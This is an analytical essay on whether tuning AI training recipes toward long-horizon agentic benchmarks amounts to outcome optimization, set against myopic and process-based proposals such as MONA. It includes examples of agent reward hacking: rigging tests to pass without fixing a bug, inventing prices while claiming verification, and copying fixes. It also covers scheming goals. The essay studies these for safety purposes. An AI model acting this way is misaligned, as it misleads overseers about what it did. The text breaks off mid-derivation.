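# Tuning AI training toward agentic benchmarks, and whether it amounts to long-horizon outcome optimization

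## The training loop, the development loop and the question between them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs commands, edits files or operates a web browser, reads the result and acts again. Developers build agents using a training loop that runs inside a development loop. In the training loop, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to data and rewards. In the development loop, people train a model, score it on long tasks, study where it failed and change what goes into the next training run.

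Several safety researchers have proposed limiting the training loop so that a model earns reward only for short stretches of work, or for single steps that look right to an evaluator. The limit is meant to keep training from ever strengthening a long plan that no person can check. But a developer who accepted it would probably still choose training set-ups by how well the resulting models do on long tasks. Does that choice bring back the long-horizon outcome optimization that the limit is meant to prevent?

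The question concerns a proposed restriction, not current practice. Judging by what they publish, most developers openly reward agents for results. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLang Lab on a model that operates a computer by screenshot, mouse and keyboard, describes about 40,000 training tasks whose rewards depend on the machine's final state. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) takes a similar approach with 37,484 command-line tasks, each with a built-in checker. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewards for results can suffice even when tasks are long and interactive.

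### How reinforcement learning changes a model

An agent has to fix a small accounting program that drops the last row whenever it exports a table. The agent receives a description of the fault and a copy of the code. It opens some files, runs the program, finds a loop that stops one row early, edits it, runs the tests and says it is done. A training episode is a single attempt at a task like this one, from the first action to the last reward that can affect the update.

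Reinforcement learning makes actions that preceded high reward more likely and actions that preceded low reward less likely. In the version that *Explore More, Drift Less* sets out, the model attempts the same task several times. A suite of unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour) scores every attempt, a formula turns the scores into "advantages", and the software shifts the weights accordingly before the model tries the next batch of tasks. *Qwen-CUA* gives the formula for the advantage of attempt *i*:

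$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts at the export bug pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a passing attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and a failing one roughly −0.6. Every action in a passing attempt carries the same +1.7, pointless detours included, and only repetition over many attempts separates the useful actions from the idle ones. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For that reason the Qwen team kept only those tasks that its model solved at least once, but not every time, in eight trial runs.

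The horizon of an action is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between it and the latest result that can reinforce it. If the agent opens the right file at step 2 and the tests run after step 30, the horizon of that action is 28 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step *i* with the expected sum

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, point out that $\gamma = 0$ leaves only the first term. This is myopic optimization: the software updates each action on its immediate reward and never on later ones.

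The length of a training sample is a poor guide to the horizon, because a sample can be one turn long when the horizon is hundreds of turns. A complete computer-use session, with all its screenshots, is too long to process at once, so the Qwen team cuts it into slices and gives each slice the reward from the end of the whole session. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on another agent for graphical interfaces, describes cutting training data down to single turns while still optimizing over whole trajectories, which are the full records of what an agent saw and did.

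In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith warns that developers may call any natural-looking unit an episode, such as one game of chess or one chat with a user. He calls this the "intuitive episode" and distinguishes it from the "incentivized episode", the span over which the consequences of an action can influence the training updates. The two can differ in length. For example, someone who treated each word-piece a language model predicts as an episode might conclude that training never pushes the model to look further ahead. That would be wrong, because standard training also favours internal computation that helps with later word-pieces. A proposal that promises short episodes should therefore be judged by the length of its incentivized episodes.

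### One task under two kinds of reward

An outcome reward depends on the final result of an attempt. For the export bug, a grader runs the tests once the agent has stopped. The reward may be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it may be the fraction of tests that pass, so passing nine out of ten gives 0.9.

With a process reward, an evaluator scores each step on whether it looks right. The evaluator may be a person or a model trained to stand in for one. Reproducing the fault before touching the code would score well, while rewriting the whole export module on a hunch would score badly. The evaluator doesn't wait for the tests, so a step's score stays the same even if a sensible edit turns out not to work or the reckless rewrite happens to succeed.

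The difference matters most when an agent can cheat. Suppose that at step 4 it changes a setting so that the tests read their expected outputs from a temporary folder, and at step 17 it saves the program's own faulty export into that folder. Neither step alone makes the tests pass, and either could be mistaken for routine maintenance, but together they earn a perfect score without fixing the bug. Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. This example is multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that are each insufficient alone. An outcome reward reinforces both steps. A process reward for step 4 depends on the evaluator's judgment of the changed setting, and the later success doesn't increase it.

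*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about tampering in general terms: an agent may still do things that affect later evaluations, but process-based training does not optimize for those effects, because they don't change the reward for the action that caused them. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) contrasts the two kinds of reward more formally, using a task where a model must find a route through a network of points. The outcome reward is 1 if the entire route is valid and reaches the target. The process reward subtracts 1 for any move between unconnected points and adds 1 for reaching the target, without checking the route as a whole.

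Frequent reward can still depend on outcomes, unlike pure process reward. *Tev* (2026), from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, rewards agents at every step of a long task, but it bases the reward on verified progress, which depends on what the agent's actions have brought about. Such a scheme would not satisfy someone who wanted to keep results out of training. Process reward is not completely separate from outcomes either, because an evaluator's judgment of a step always includes some expectation of where it leads. The people who labelled reasoning steps for Uesato and colleagues could see the correct solution, and their instructions counted a step as a major mistake if it made the right answer unreachable.

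### Benchmarks, recipes and how the loops fit together

An agentic benchmark is a scored set of tasks in which a model must take many actions with tools. OSWorld-Verified covers everyday work across desktop applications. OSWorld 2.0 has longer workflows and two scores, one that counts only completed tasks and one that gives credit for partial progress. Qwen-CUA scored 18.5 for completed tasks and 48.4 with partial credit, averaging about 219 turns per task, so it often made considerable progress on tasks it did not complete.

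Benchmarks are built much like training environments, the simulated workplaces with tasks and a grader in which a model acts and earns reward. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts 12 computer-use benchmarks and more than 30,000 checkable tasks behind a single interface for both evaluation and reinforcement learning. The difference between the two uses is that training uses the score to update the model's weights, while evaluation reports it to the developers.

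The recipe is everything developers choose before a training run: the data mixture, the environments, the reward functions and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update). *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes part of the recipe for a small model intended to be good at agentic work. Its developers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and raised the share of agentic data from 5.7% to 29.5% and then to 68.9% as the examples grew longer. They then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning, the last on agentic tasks. Developers need not make all of this themselves. *Thoughts on AI progress* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for teaching models to use a browser or a spreadsheet.

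Write *h* for a recipe, *T* for the training loop and *B* for the benchmark score. The training loop takes *h* as given and turns it into a model, *T(h)*. The development loop looks at the score and picks the next recipe:

$$h_k \;\rightarrow\; T(h_k) \;\rightarrow\; B(T(h_k)) \;\rightarrow\; h_{k+1}$$

Each pass through the development loop includes a full run of the training loop. If developers keep only the changes that raise *B*, they are hill-climbing on *B*.

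The Qwen team's account shows both loops. After a run, the team looked at which queries the model still failed and in which applications it was weak. It had stronger "teacher" models redo the demonstrations for those queries, added recordings of people at work and selected a new set of reinforcement learning tasks. Then it trained a fresh model from the same early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) rather than continuing from the previous agent, so only curated data and tasks carried over from one run to the next. From the last run, the team kept the checkpoint from update 800, which scored 0.770 on a validation set, over the final one, which scored 0.762. That comparison determined which model the team evaluated, although it was not part of any weight update.

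### The short-horizon proposal and the puzzle

The proposal is to train capable models only on short episodes or process rewards, so that training never reinforces long plans that people cannot check. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025) that the basic idea is to restrict AI systems to strategies that humans can understand and oversee. MONA combines myopic optimization with an approval reward, which is an overseer's advance judgement of how useful an action will be.

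Farquhar and colleagues explain the worry with move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. This is harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what people want, a high-scoring strategy that overseers don't understand may be a discovery or an exploit, and they may have no way to tell which. Longer horizons make this worse because early actions can corrupt the checks on later ones or lead to situations nobody has seen before.

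The idea dates back to at least 2022, when Ought, a group building an AI research assistant, published the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The essay proposed breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own and supervising those. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that, in mathematics, rewarding each correct step of a solution worked better than rewarding the final answer. It also claimed a safety benefit, because the model learns reasoning that people endorse.

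Restricting training to short horizons removes a direct pressure towards long-term goals but does not rule them out, and how much it would help is disputable. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he expects reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". He said the natural prediction is a model that grabs reward within that window, not one with ambitions that need years, but he granted that the habit might generalize to longer tasks. Carlsmith goes further, arguing that a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could end up with the goal of collecting them for all time.

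Another drawback of MONA is that a model trained with it will not learn strategies that are excellent but incomprehensible. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman give some reason to think this drawback is tolerable, since they expect most of AI's value to come from systems with only short-term goals.

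Suppose a developer adopts the restriction in full. An evaluator scores each action of the agent that repairs the export bug, and the developer never uses test results to update the weights. The developer trains twelve such models, varying the data and the instructions to the evaluator, runs them all on a benchmark of long repair jobs, and releases the one whose repairs pass the most tests. Training used only process rewards, but results on long tasks still determined which model was released.

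Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In one experiment, Uesato and colleagues treated each step of a mathematical solution as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, a second model trained on human judgements of steps picked the best, and the first model learned to imitate the picks. The researchers repeated this for five rounds and kept the version with the fewest wrong final answers. The structure is the same, though choosing among five versions on grade-school arithmetic involves very little selection.

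Developers can also raise long-task scores without rewarding long tasks. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports a preliminary result in which further reinforcement learning on retrieving and combining facts from long texts raised an existing agent's scores by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 on BrowseComp, two agentic benchmarks. The result covers only one agent and two benchmarks, but it suggests that a developer under the restriction would still have a way to raise benchmark scores.

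Ought's essay had already classed hyperparameter search as outcome-based optimization. One view is that this is correct, and that a development loop steered by long-task results optimizes for long-horizon outcomes whatever the training loop rewards. A second view is that choosing among finished recipes is a different and much weaker kind of selection than reinforcing particular actions for their consequences. A third view is that the answer depends on how far long-task results determine the rewards themselves.

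## How developers tune data, environments and settings toward agentic benchmarks

The three views differ over what it means for developers to revise a recipe between training runs, so this section describes what they revise and what they look at when they do it. Several teams published detailed accounts in 2026, and *Qwen-CUA* comes closest to covering the whole cycle. Almost all the agents in these accounts earned outcome rewards, so the accounts show how the development loop works today but not how well it would work for a developer who had given up outcome rewards.

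### Choosing targets and starting a run

Developers start a cycle by choosing benchmarks. The choice affects training as well as measurement, because developers often model their training tasks on the benchmarks they want to do well on. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent on code repair, new software features, command-line work and office tasks, with rewards based on task results. They then scored it on five benchmarks that cover the same four kinds of work. To make the training tasks about software features, they adapted the procedure that had produced FeatureBench, one of the five benchmarks.

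*AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a more systematic approach. Before building any tasks, the team devised a way to classify them by domain, the capabilities they need and what makes them hard. The scheme covers 90 broad domains, ten capabilities and eight sources of difficulty. The companion benchmark, OmniaBench, has 1,431 tasks with the same labels as the training data, so a low score on one kind of task points to the kind of data to make more of.

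During a run, the developer watches a training curve, which plots the average reward of recent attempts. In the last reinforcement learning run for *Qwen-CUA*, the raw curve was noisy because each batch mixed different kinds of task. The smoothed curve dipped to about 0.49 early on and then climbed to about 0.64. The developer can respond by stopping early or by changing settings for the next run. The Qwen team, for example, found it important to treat above-average and below-average attempts slightly differently. As the model drifts away from the version that produced an attempt, the update from that attempt fades out, and it fades sooner if the attempt was below average.

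A curve can also show that a run has gone wrong. When Zhang and colleagues alternated between task families from one batch to the next, their agent began making tool-use errors and its reward collapsed. Including every family in every batch kept training stable.

### Reading scores and failed attempts

The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a 27-billion-parameter model in two stages. The average uses the tests-passed score for FeatureBench.

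| Benchmark | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (office tasks) | 60.2 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Claw-Anything (office tasks) | 12.0 | 51.3 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 40.5 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 67.4 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| FeatureBench, tests passed | 37.9 | 28.6 | 39.9 |
| FeatureBench, features completed | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
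| Average | 43.6 | 54.2 | 60.1 |

The average rose by more than ten points in the first stage, but the share of FeatureBench tests passed fell by nine points. Stage 1 had no training tasks about software features, and the FeatureBench score recovered when Stage 2 added 3,104 of them. The researchers planned both stages in advance to imitate the arrival of new tasks during a long project, so they didn't add the tasks in response to the drop. Still, a drop like this would prompt a developer to change the training mixture, and the recovery shows what such a change can do. The biggest gain by far came on Claw-Anything, which supplied training tasks as well as test tasks.

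Developers can find a model's weaknesses more easily when scores are broken down by type of task. On OSWorld-Verified, the finished *Qwen-CUA* model earned 92.3% of the available credit in the image editor GIMP but only 77.9% on tasks that involve several applications. During development, the Qwen team used weak domains and failed queries to guide its choice of new demonstrations. For some of these, people recorded themselves working on their own files and in professional software such as Blender. They didn't write down their reasoning, so a model reconstructed a rationale for each action, and the team discarded rationales that didn't fit what was on the screen or what the person did.

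*AgentOmnia* uses a language model to find out why an agent's attempt at a task failed. The model is given the task, the full record of the attempt and the grader's verdict, and looks for errors such as choosing the wrong tool, filling in an invalid argument or calling tools in the wrong order. In one example, a user asks for a flight to New York and a hotel near the arrival airport. The agent finds a flight to JFK but then looks for a hotel in the departure city. A second pass groups failures like this one across tasks and identifies the shared weakness, in this case a failure to use one tool's output in the next tool call.

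### From failures to missing skills

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares failed attempts with successful ones, because many things go wrong in a failed attempt and some are unrelated to the failure. A language model first reads both kinds of attempt and draws up a fixed list of skills. It then rereads the attempts and marks each skill as unnecessary for the task, present or lacking.

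For a skill *c*, let $ER^-(c)$ be the share of failed attempts lacking the skill, out of the failed attempts that needed it. Let $ER^+(c)$ be the same share among successful attempts, and $Cov(c)$ the fraction of all failed attempts in which the skill was needed and lacking. The method keeps a skill for training only if

$$ER^-(c) - ER^+(c) \geq 0.20 \quad \text{and} \quad Cov(c) \geq 0.10$$

Suppose a customer-service agent makes 200 attempts and fails 120. Checking whether a ticket is refundable matters in 90 of the failures, and the agent skips the check in 36 of them. The error rate in failures is therefore 0.40 (36 of 90), and coverage is 0.30 (36 of 120). The check also matters in 60 of the successes, where the agent skips it 6 times, for an error rate of 0.10. The gap between the two error rates is 0.30, so the skill qualifies. If a fault were equally common in successes and failures,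 the gap would be zero and the method would ignore it, however serious it looked. The method therefore uses results on long tasks to choose which skills are worth training.

On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, this procedure identified four skills: reasoning over structured data, completing tasks with several steps, checking preconditions and calling tools precisely. The first three came up in all ten repeated analyses and the fourth in eight. A second language model then wrote a training environment for each skill. Each environment kept the tools and rules of the original, but success depended mainly on that one skill. The grader compared the final state of the database with the correct one and checked that the agent had told the user the right result. This is still an outcome reward, though for a narrower task than the benchmark's.

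Kang and colleagues trained a separate set of add-on weights for each skill, then trained a switch to select among them. The pass rate on τ²-Bench rose from 32.9% to 48.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, where diagnosis and training used a separate collection of coding tasks, it rose from 26% to 41%. Gains were smaller with a stronger starting model, from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-Bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

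With a matched training budget, ordinary reinforcement learning on the τ²-Bench environment itself reached only 37.8%. The full method's higher score does not establish that turning long failures into narrow exercises works better than rewarding success on the long tasks directly, because the full method also has several sets of add-on weights to choose from. The closer comparison is with a single set trained on a single skill, which reached 40.3%. On the 164 test tasks, that is about four more solved than with direct training, which is too few to show which approach is better.

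### Building or buying environments

Huawei's team turns each diagnosed weakness into a product requirements document, a format companies normally use to specify a new product. For the misplaced hotel, the document in *AgentOmnia* requires tasks with at least three dependent steps, such as a flight, then a hotel, then a ride. It also requires decoy identifiers and bookings that turn out to be unavailable. Language models then generate environments and tasks to meet these requirements. In the one round the team reports, failures on OmniaBench led to 121 new environments and 804 new tasks.

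The team checked whether the new tasks targeted the right domains by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tasks' topic distribution and that of the failures. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.196 for the new tasks and 0.603 for the original training data, so the diagnosis did steer the data. However, the measure compares only topics and doesn't show whether the tasks teach the missing skill.

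Developers can also buy environments. For an article published by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. Most of those asked about price said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The computing power spent on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task during reinforcement learning, so buying cheap, badly made tasks may not save money.

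Developers can use the same environment for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to produce successful transcripts that a model learns to imitate. An employee of one start-up estimated that demand for reinforcement learning was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking. A founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to be more interested in imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. These are impressions from sellers, who often don't know how customers use their environments. Another founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing transcripts to imitate.

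### Adjusting the mixture

Once a developer has new tasks and demonstrations, it has to decide how much of each to use. For the supervised stage of *AgentOmnia*, the team trained the model on each source of data separately and measured how much data it needed before its score on validation tasks levelled off. The team then divided the 53,000 training examples among the sources in proportion to those amounts.

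In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) ran more controlled tests at NVIDIA. They studied midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later fine-tuning. Most of their mixture was ordinary software material, such as code repositories and records of proposed changes, but it also included transcripts of agents at work. To test whether the transcripts were worth adding, they trained one copy of a model on 100 billion tokens (word-pieces) of the full mixture and another on a version without transcripts. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning and compared them with a copy that had skipped midtraining.

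On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on the full mixture scored 63.5, compared with 60.5 without the transcripts and 59.7 without midtraining. On the noisier Terminal-Bench, the corresponding scores were 25.1, 18.5 and 22.9. The researchers nevertheless limited transcripts to 10–15% of the mixture, because earlier work suggested that too much data of this kind makes a model harder to improve later with reinforcement learning.

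They chose hyperparameters in the same way. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. For the smaller of their two models they chose 0.00005, which favoured agentic scores, and for the larger they chose 0.00001, which better preserved general abilities.

This is the published case closest to the developer in the previous section who rejects outcome rewards but still compares finished models on long tasks. Midtraining uses no rewards, and the model only learns to predict text. The researchers chose that text partly based on benchmark results, but never used those results in a weight update. It isn't a clean example of the restricted regime, because the transcripts came from other agents, some of which had probably been trained with outcome rewards, and the researchers filtered out unfinished attempts.

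Singhal and colleagues also looked for a way to guide decisions with less compute. They measured how well a model predicted unseen code and how well it could reconstruct a file from its edit history. These scores improved with midtraining but didn't track results after fine-tuning closely enough to be useful. The team found no good substitute for measuring results on long tasks. They could, however, rely on agentic benchmarks run after a shorter round of fine-tuning, on 33 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

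*Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives an idea of how much the midtraining mixture can matter when the reinforcement learning afterwards stays the same. A model scored 0.175 after midtraining on a human-designed mixture, 0.117 after one that gave 15 datasets equal shares, and 0.095 with no midtraining. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant. AI agents also designed mixtures, some of which did far better than the human one and others far worse.

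### Adjusting the difficulty

Many developers select training tasks by how often the model solves them. The Qwen team uses a simple version of this practice, keeping tasks that the model solves in one to seven out of eight trials. People who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a developer might discard a task once the rate reached about 70%. Huawei's team sampled evenly from tasks that its model solved between 0 and 80% of the time.

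Zhang and colleagues adjust the difficulty continuously. For most task families they reserve 20% of attempts for tasks the agent has never solved, 60% for tasks it has solved at least once and 20% for tasks from an earlier stage, so that it doesn't forget them. Within the middle group, a task's chance of selection depends on its recent success rate $p$ through the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(p - 0.25)^2}{2 \cdot 0.25^2}\right)$$

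The weight is highest, at 1, for a task the agent solved in two of its last eight attempts, and about 0.01 for a task it solved every time.

When every attempt at a task fails, *AgentOmnia* starts the agent again partway through a known good solution. In the first pass over the data, the starting point moves forward by, for example, a fifth of the solution at a time until an attempt succeeds. It moves back towards the beginning as the agent improves. The agent has less of the task to complete by itself, but the reward still depends on how the task ends.

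All these methods depend on measuring how often whole attempts succeed, because a model learns nothing from outcome rewards when every attempt gets the same score. A developer using only process rewards would have less reason to filter tasks by their results, since it would be enough for the evaluator's scores to vary between steps. Results might then stop influencing the training recipe through task filtering.

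### Repairing graders and changing rewards

A high reward is also a reason to read the transcript, because the agent may have earned it by reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. In a coding task, for example, an agent might look up later versions of the project and copy the fix. One founder said that checking an environment against such tricks takes "many many iterations".

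Huawei's team uses a language model to audit suspicious high-reward attempts and separate reward hacking from errors by the grader or the environment. In one case in *AgentOmnia*, an agent planning purchases invented prices for groceries that weren't on the list and claimed to have verified the total. In another, which a check of the final plan alone would miss, an agent chose the best combination of suppliers but claimed it was optimal without having ruled out the alternatives.

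The team also uses its comparisons of successful and failed attempts to add new rewards. In some tasks up to 10% of tool calls were malformed, and more than 70% of those occurred in failed attempts, so the team rewarded valid formatting. Failed agents also tended to repeat the same call until they ran out of context, instead of asking the user for the missing information. This suggested adding rewards that encourage asking and discourage repeated calls.

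These added rewards complicate the distinction between outcome and process. An evaluator could score a clarifying question when the agent asks it, before the result is known, but the reason for rewarding such questions would be that attempts without them tended to fail. The agents' main rewards here still depended on results, since the team's rules and rubrics gave each attempt a 0 or a 1 and every action in the attempt shared the same advantage. However, a developer who never rewarded results could use the same analysis to make a list of approved behaviours.

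### Retraining and deciding what to keep

The developer then trains again and compares the results. In the last reinforcement learning run for *Qwen-CUA*, the checkpoint the team kept scored 0.770 on validation tasks, up from 0.734 before the run. A full run of this kind takes 512 GPUs about five days, or about 61,000 GPU-hours, so even a large company needs a good reason to repeat it.

Over the whole project the gains were much larger. The company's earlier model, Qwen3.7, scored 73.3 on OSWorld-Verified, and Qwen-CUA scored 86.2. On OSWorld 2.0 the share of completed tasks rose from 2.5% to 18.5%. The team plots evaluation scores for intermediate checkpoints, but warns against treating the slopes as controlled evidence of how fast training converges or scales. The teacher models, demonstrations, range of applications and reinforcement learning tasks all changed between iterations. The plot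 shows that the revisions worked together to raise scores, but not which of them mattered.

The single round in *AgentOmnia* is easier to interpret but had a small effect. After training on the 804 new tasks, the model's score on the harder part of OmniaBench rose from 37.11% to 38.49%, which is about nine more tasks out of 644 and could be chance. Earlier training had raised that score much more, from 9.16% to 37.11%. The average score on three other benchmarks, whose results played no part in choosing this round's tasks, rose from 43.22% to 44.14%. *AgentOmnia* calls the evidence preliminary.

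Huawei's team removed two common terms from its training formula. One penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and the team found that this held back improvement. The other encouraged more random output, but it made answers longer without making the agent's behaviour usefully more varied.

Sometimes the comparison exposes a new weakness. When the Qwen team gave its finished agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, the average number of turns it needed on MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal computer tasks, fell from 63.6 to 49.1, but its score also fell, from 58.7 to 55.1. The team attributes the lower score to the model not having learned when to switch between the two interfaces, and proposes training it to do so.

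### What is known about closed laboratories

Developers of the leading closed models publish much less about how they revise their recipes. Barber and Denain report that these labs buy environments on contracts often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and that they are building more of them in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. They also cite a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Their interviewees describe a growing interest in longer tasks, repeated repair of graders and careful control of difficulty, which fits the cycle in the published accounts.

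It is reasonable to infer that closed laboratories run the rest of the cycle the same way, sorting failures on agentic benchmarks into missing skills and keeping the changes that raise the score. Several independent teams have arrived at similar procedures, and closed laboratories have the same reasons to use them. The interviews don't cover how many versions of a recipe a laboratory tries, which scores decide between them, or how often it reverses a change. Those details would show how strongly the development loop selects for long-task results.

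## The view that the development loop is outcome optimization

On this view, a developer who chooses training recipes by their results on long tasks is optimizing for those results, whatever the training loop rewards. The view relies on a classification from Ought. The formal argument below is a reconstruction that combines this classification with standard facts about reinforcement learning. None of the researchers whose work supports the argument presented it in this form.

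### Ought's spectrum

Ought placed machine learning systems on a spectrum based on how people judge their components. At the outcome end, people judge a component by how well it works in practice, and at the process end, by whether it is structurally the right thing to do. Engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope was process-based, because it came from understanding the telescope's modules and deployment plan rather than from seeing many similar telescopes succeed.

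The essay gives three examples of outcome-based methods. Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce error on training data, and policy gradient methods adjust a model towards actions with high expected reward. Neural architecture search chooses a network's design and hyperparameters to get a low validation loss, which is the error on data kept out of training. It repeatedly picks settings, trains a network and uses the score to pick the next settings, rather than adjusting individual weights. If this belongs in the same category as gradient descent, then a method is outcome-based when a person or program uses empirical results to make choices, and a development loop steered by benchmark scores qualifies.

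Ought's classification doesn't quite extend automatically to the development loop, because Ought had automated search in mind, not people comparing scores, and a validation loss need not involve any long-run result. But having people do the choosing doesn't change what they choose for, and replacing validation loss with success on a 200-step task increases the worry. The classification also applies to newer proposals, since *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* treats MONA as another name for the same idea.

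Ought also described systems between the two ends, which is more awkward for the view. One is a business adviser that imitates decisions people judged sensible in advance, but uses predicted long-term results to choose among several that look about equally good. A developer who trains twelve models on process rewards and releases the one with the best benchmark score is doing something very similar. Ought concluded that "we're likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based when AI becomes transformative, with a little outcome-based optimization mixed in. Anyone who holds the strong view therefore has to show that the amount of outcome-based optimization can become large.

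### The pull of the final metric

One reason to expect growth, according to Ought, is that outcome-based optimization is an attractor, meaning that once a system has moved towards it, moving back is hard. Suppose a team builds a system from parts that each have a clear job, such as finding papers, extracting claims and summarizing them, and tracks how satisfied users are with the final answer. The team can almost always raise satisfaction by adjusting all the parts together, but after enough adjustment no part does its original job any more. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has a component that looks like a model of the world, but because its components are trained together to maximize reward, this one only has to be useful for picking winning moves. Ought also pointed out that computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones.

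According to the essay, process-based systems might also remain process-based. One part of such a system could propose a change that improves the final metric but blurs the components' roles, and another part could reject it for breaking the rule that every component has a distinct role. A reader replied in the comments that this only moves the problem, because it doesn't explain why maintainers under strong pressure to optimize the final metric would add such a rule. The same reader thought cost was a more promising reason for process-based systems to last, since a developer can reuse a general-purpose vision component in many robots. According to a separate comment, maintainers also have reason to distrust a system tuned only to a metric, because it may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

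Banning outcome rewards removes the most direct way for this pressure to affect training, but it can still act through the training recipe. If managers still judge a team on results, the team can revise the data, the evaluator's instructions and the hyperparameters until the results improve.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described this habit in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. From what he hears, every company has teams that produce new reinforcement learning environments, and he thinks people inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" (evaluations, including benchmarks). He imagined a researcher who wants the evals to look great at release and asks what training would help. Patel replied that he liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers".

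Sutskever was repeating what he had heard, and the environments he described mostly use outcome rewards. The published accounts are firmer evidence. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, built training tasks with a procedure adapted from one of the benchmarks they reported. Sutskever mentioned the practice to explain why models do much better on tests than in use. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours but becomes a worse programmer than a gifted friend who practised for 100. If he is right, the development loop does optimize for outcomes, but those outcomes are benchmark scores, and general competence at long tasks follows less reliably.

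### Two recipes and one benchmark

An invented example shows how this could happen without any outcome reward. An agent has to repair faulty programs and write tests for its repairs. The benchmark counts a task as solved if the repaired program passes the agent's own tests, which is a poor but plausible design. During training, an evaluator scores each step before any test runs.

The developer tries two reasonable sets of instructions for the evaluator. One favours thorough tests that cover unusual inputs, and the other favours brief, readable tests that run quickly. The model trained on the first set solves 60% of the benchmark, and the model trained on the second solves 80%. Suppose that each model actually repairs 60 programs in 100. The second model's other 20 successes are bad repairs that the tests were too weak to catch. The developer sees only the two scores, and so keeps the instructions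 that favour brief tests.

The training loop never rewarded an episode for its benchmark result. When the agent wrote a brief test at step 12, its reward depended only on how the evaluator judged the test at that step. But the evaluator favoured brief tests because they had led to better benchmark results many steps later in a different run.

Outcome training would have pushed the model in the same direction. Suppose half of a large batch of attempts have thorough tests, half have brief ones, and each attempt is rewarded for passing. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the average advantage is about +0.22 for attempts with brief tests and −0.22 for those with thorough tests, and the model would drift towards brief tests. A developer who read the transcripts might notice the problem under either method, but one who only compared the scores would wrongly favor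 brief tests, just as outcome training would.

### The derivation

The general argument treats the two loops as one maximization inside another. Write $s$ for the situation an agent is in, including everything it has seen so far, and $a$ for an action. A recipe $h$ fixes a step reward $r_h(s,a)$. If myopic training succeeds completely, it produces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward:

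$$\pi_h(s) = \arg\max_a \, r_h(s,a)$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected benchmark score of a policy. The developer looks for the recipe whose finished model scores best:

$$h^\star = \arg\max_h \, J(\pi_h)$$

Outcome training looks for the policy with the highest $J$ directly. To compare the two, define $Q^\star(s,a)$, the long-run value function, as the expected final score if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that always picks the action with the highest $Q^\star$ gets the best score any agent can get, because at every step it keeps the best remaining course open. So if one of the available recipes has $r_h = Q^\star$, then

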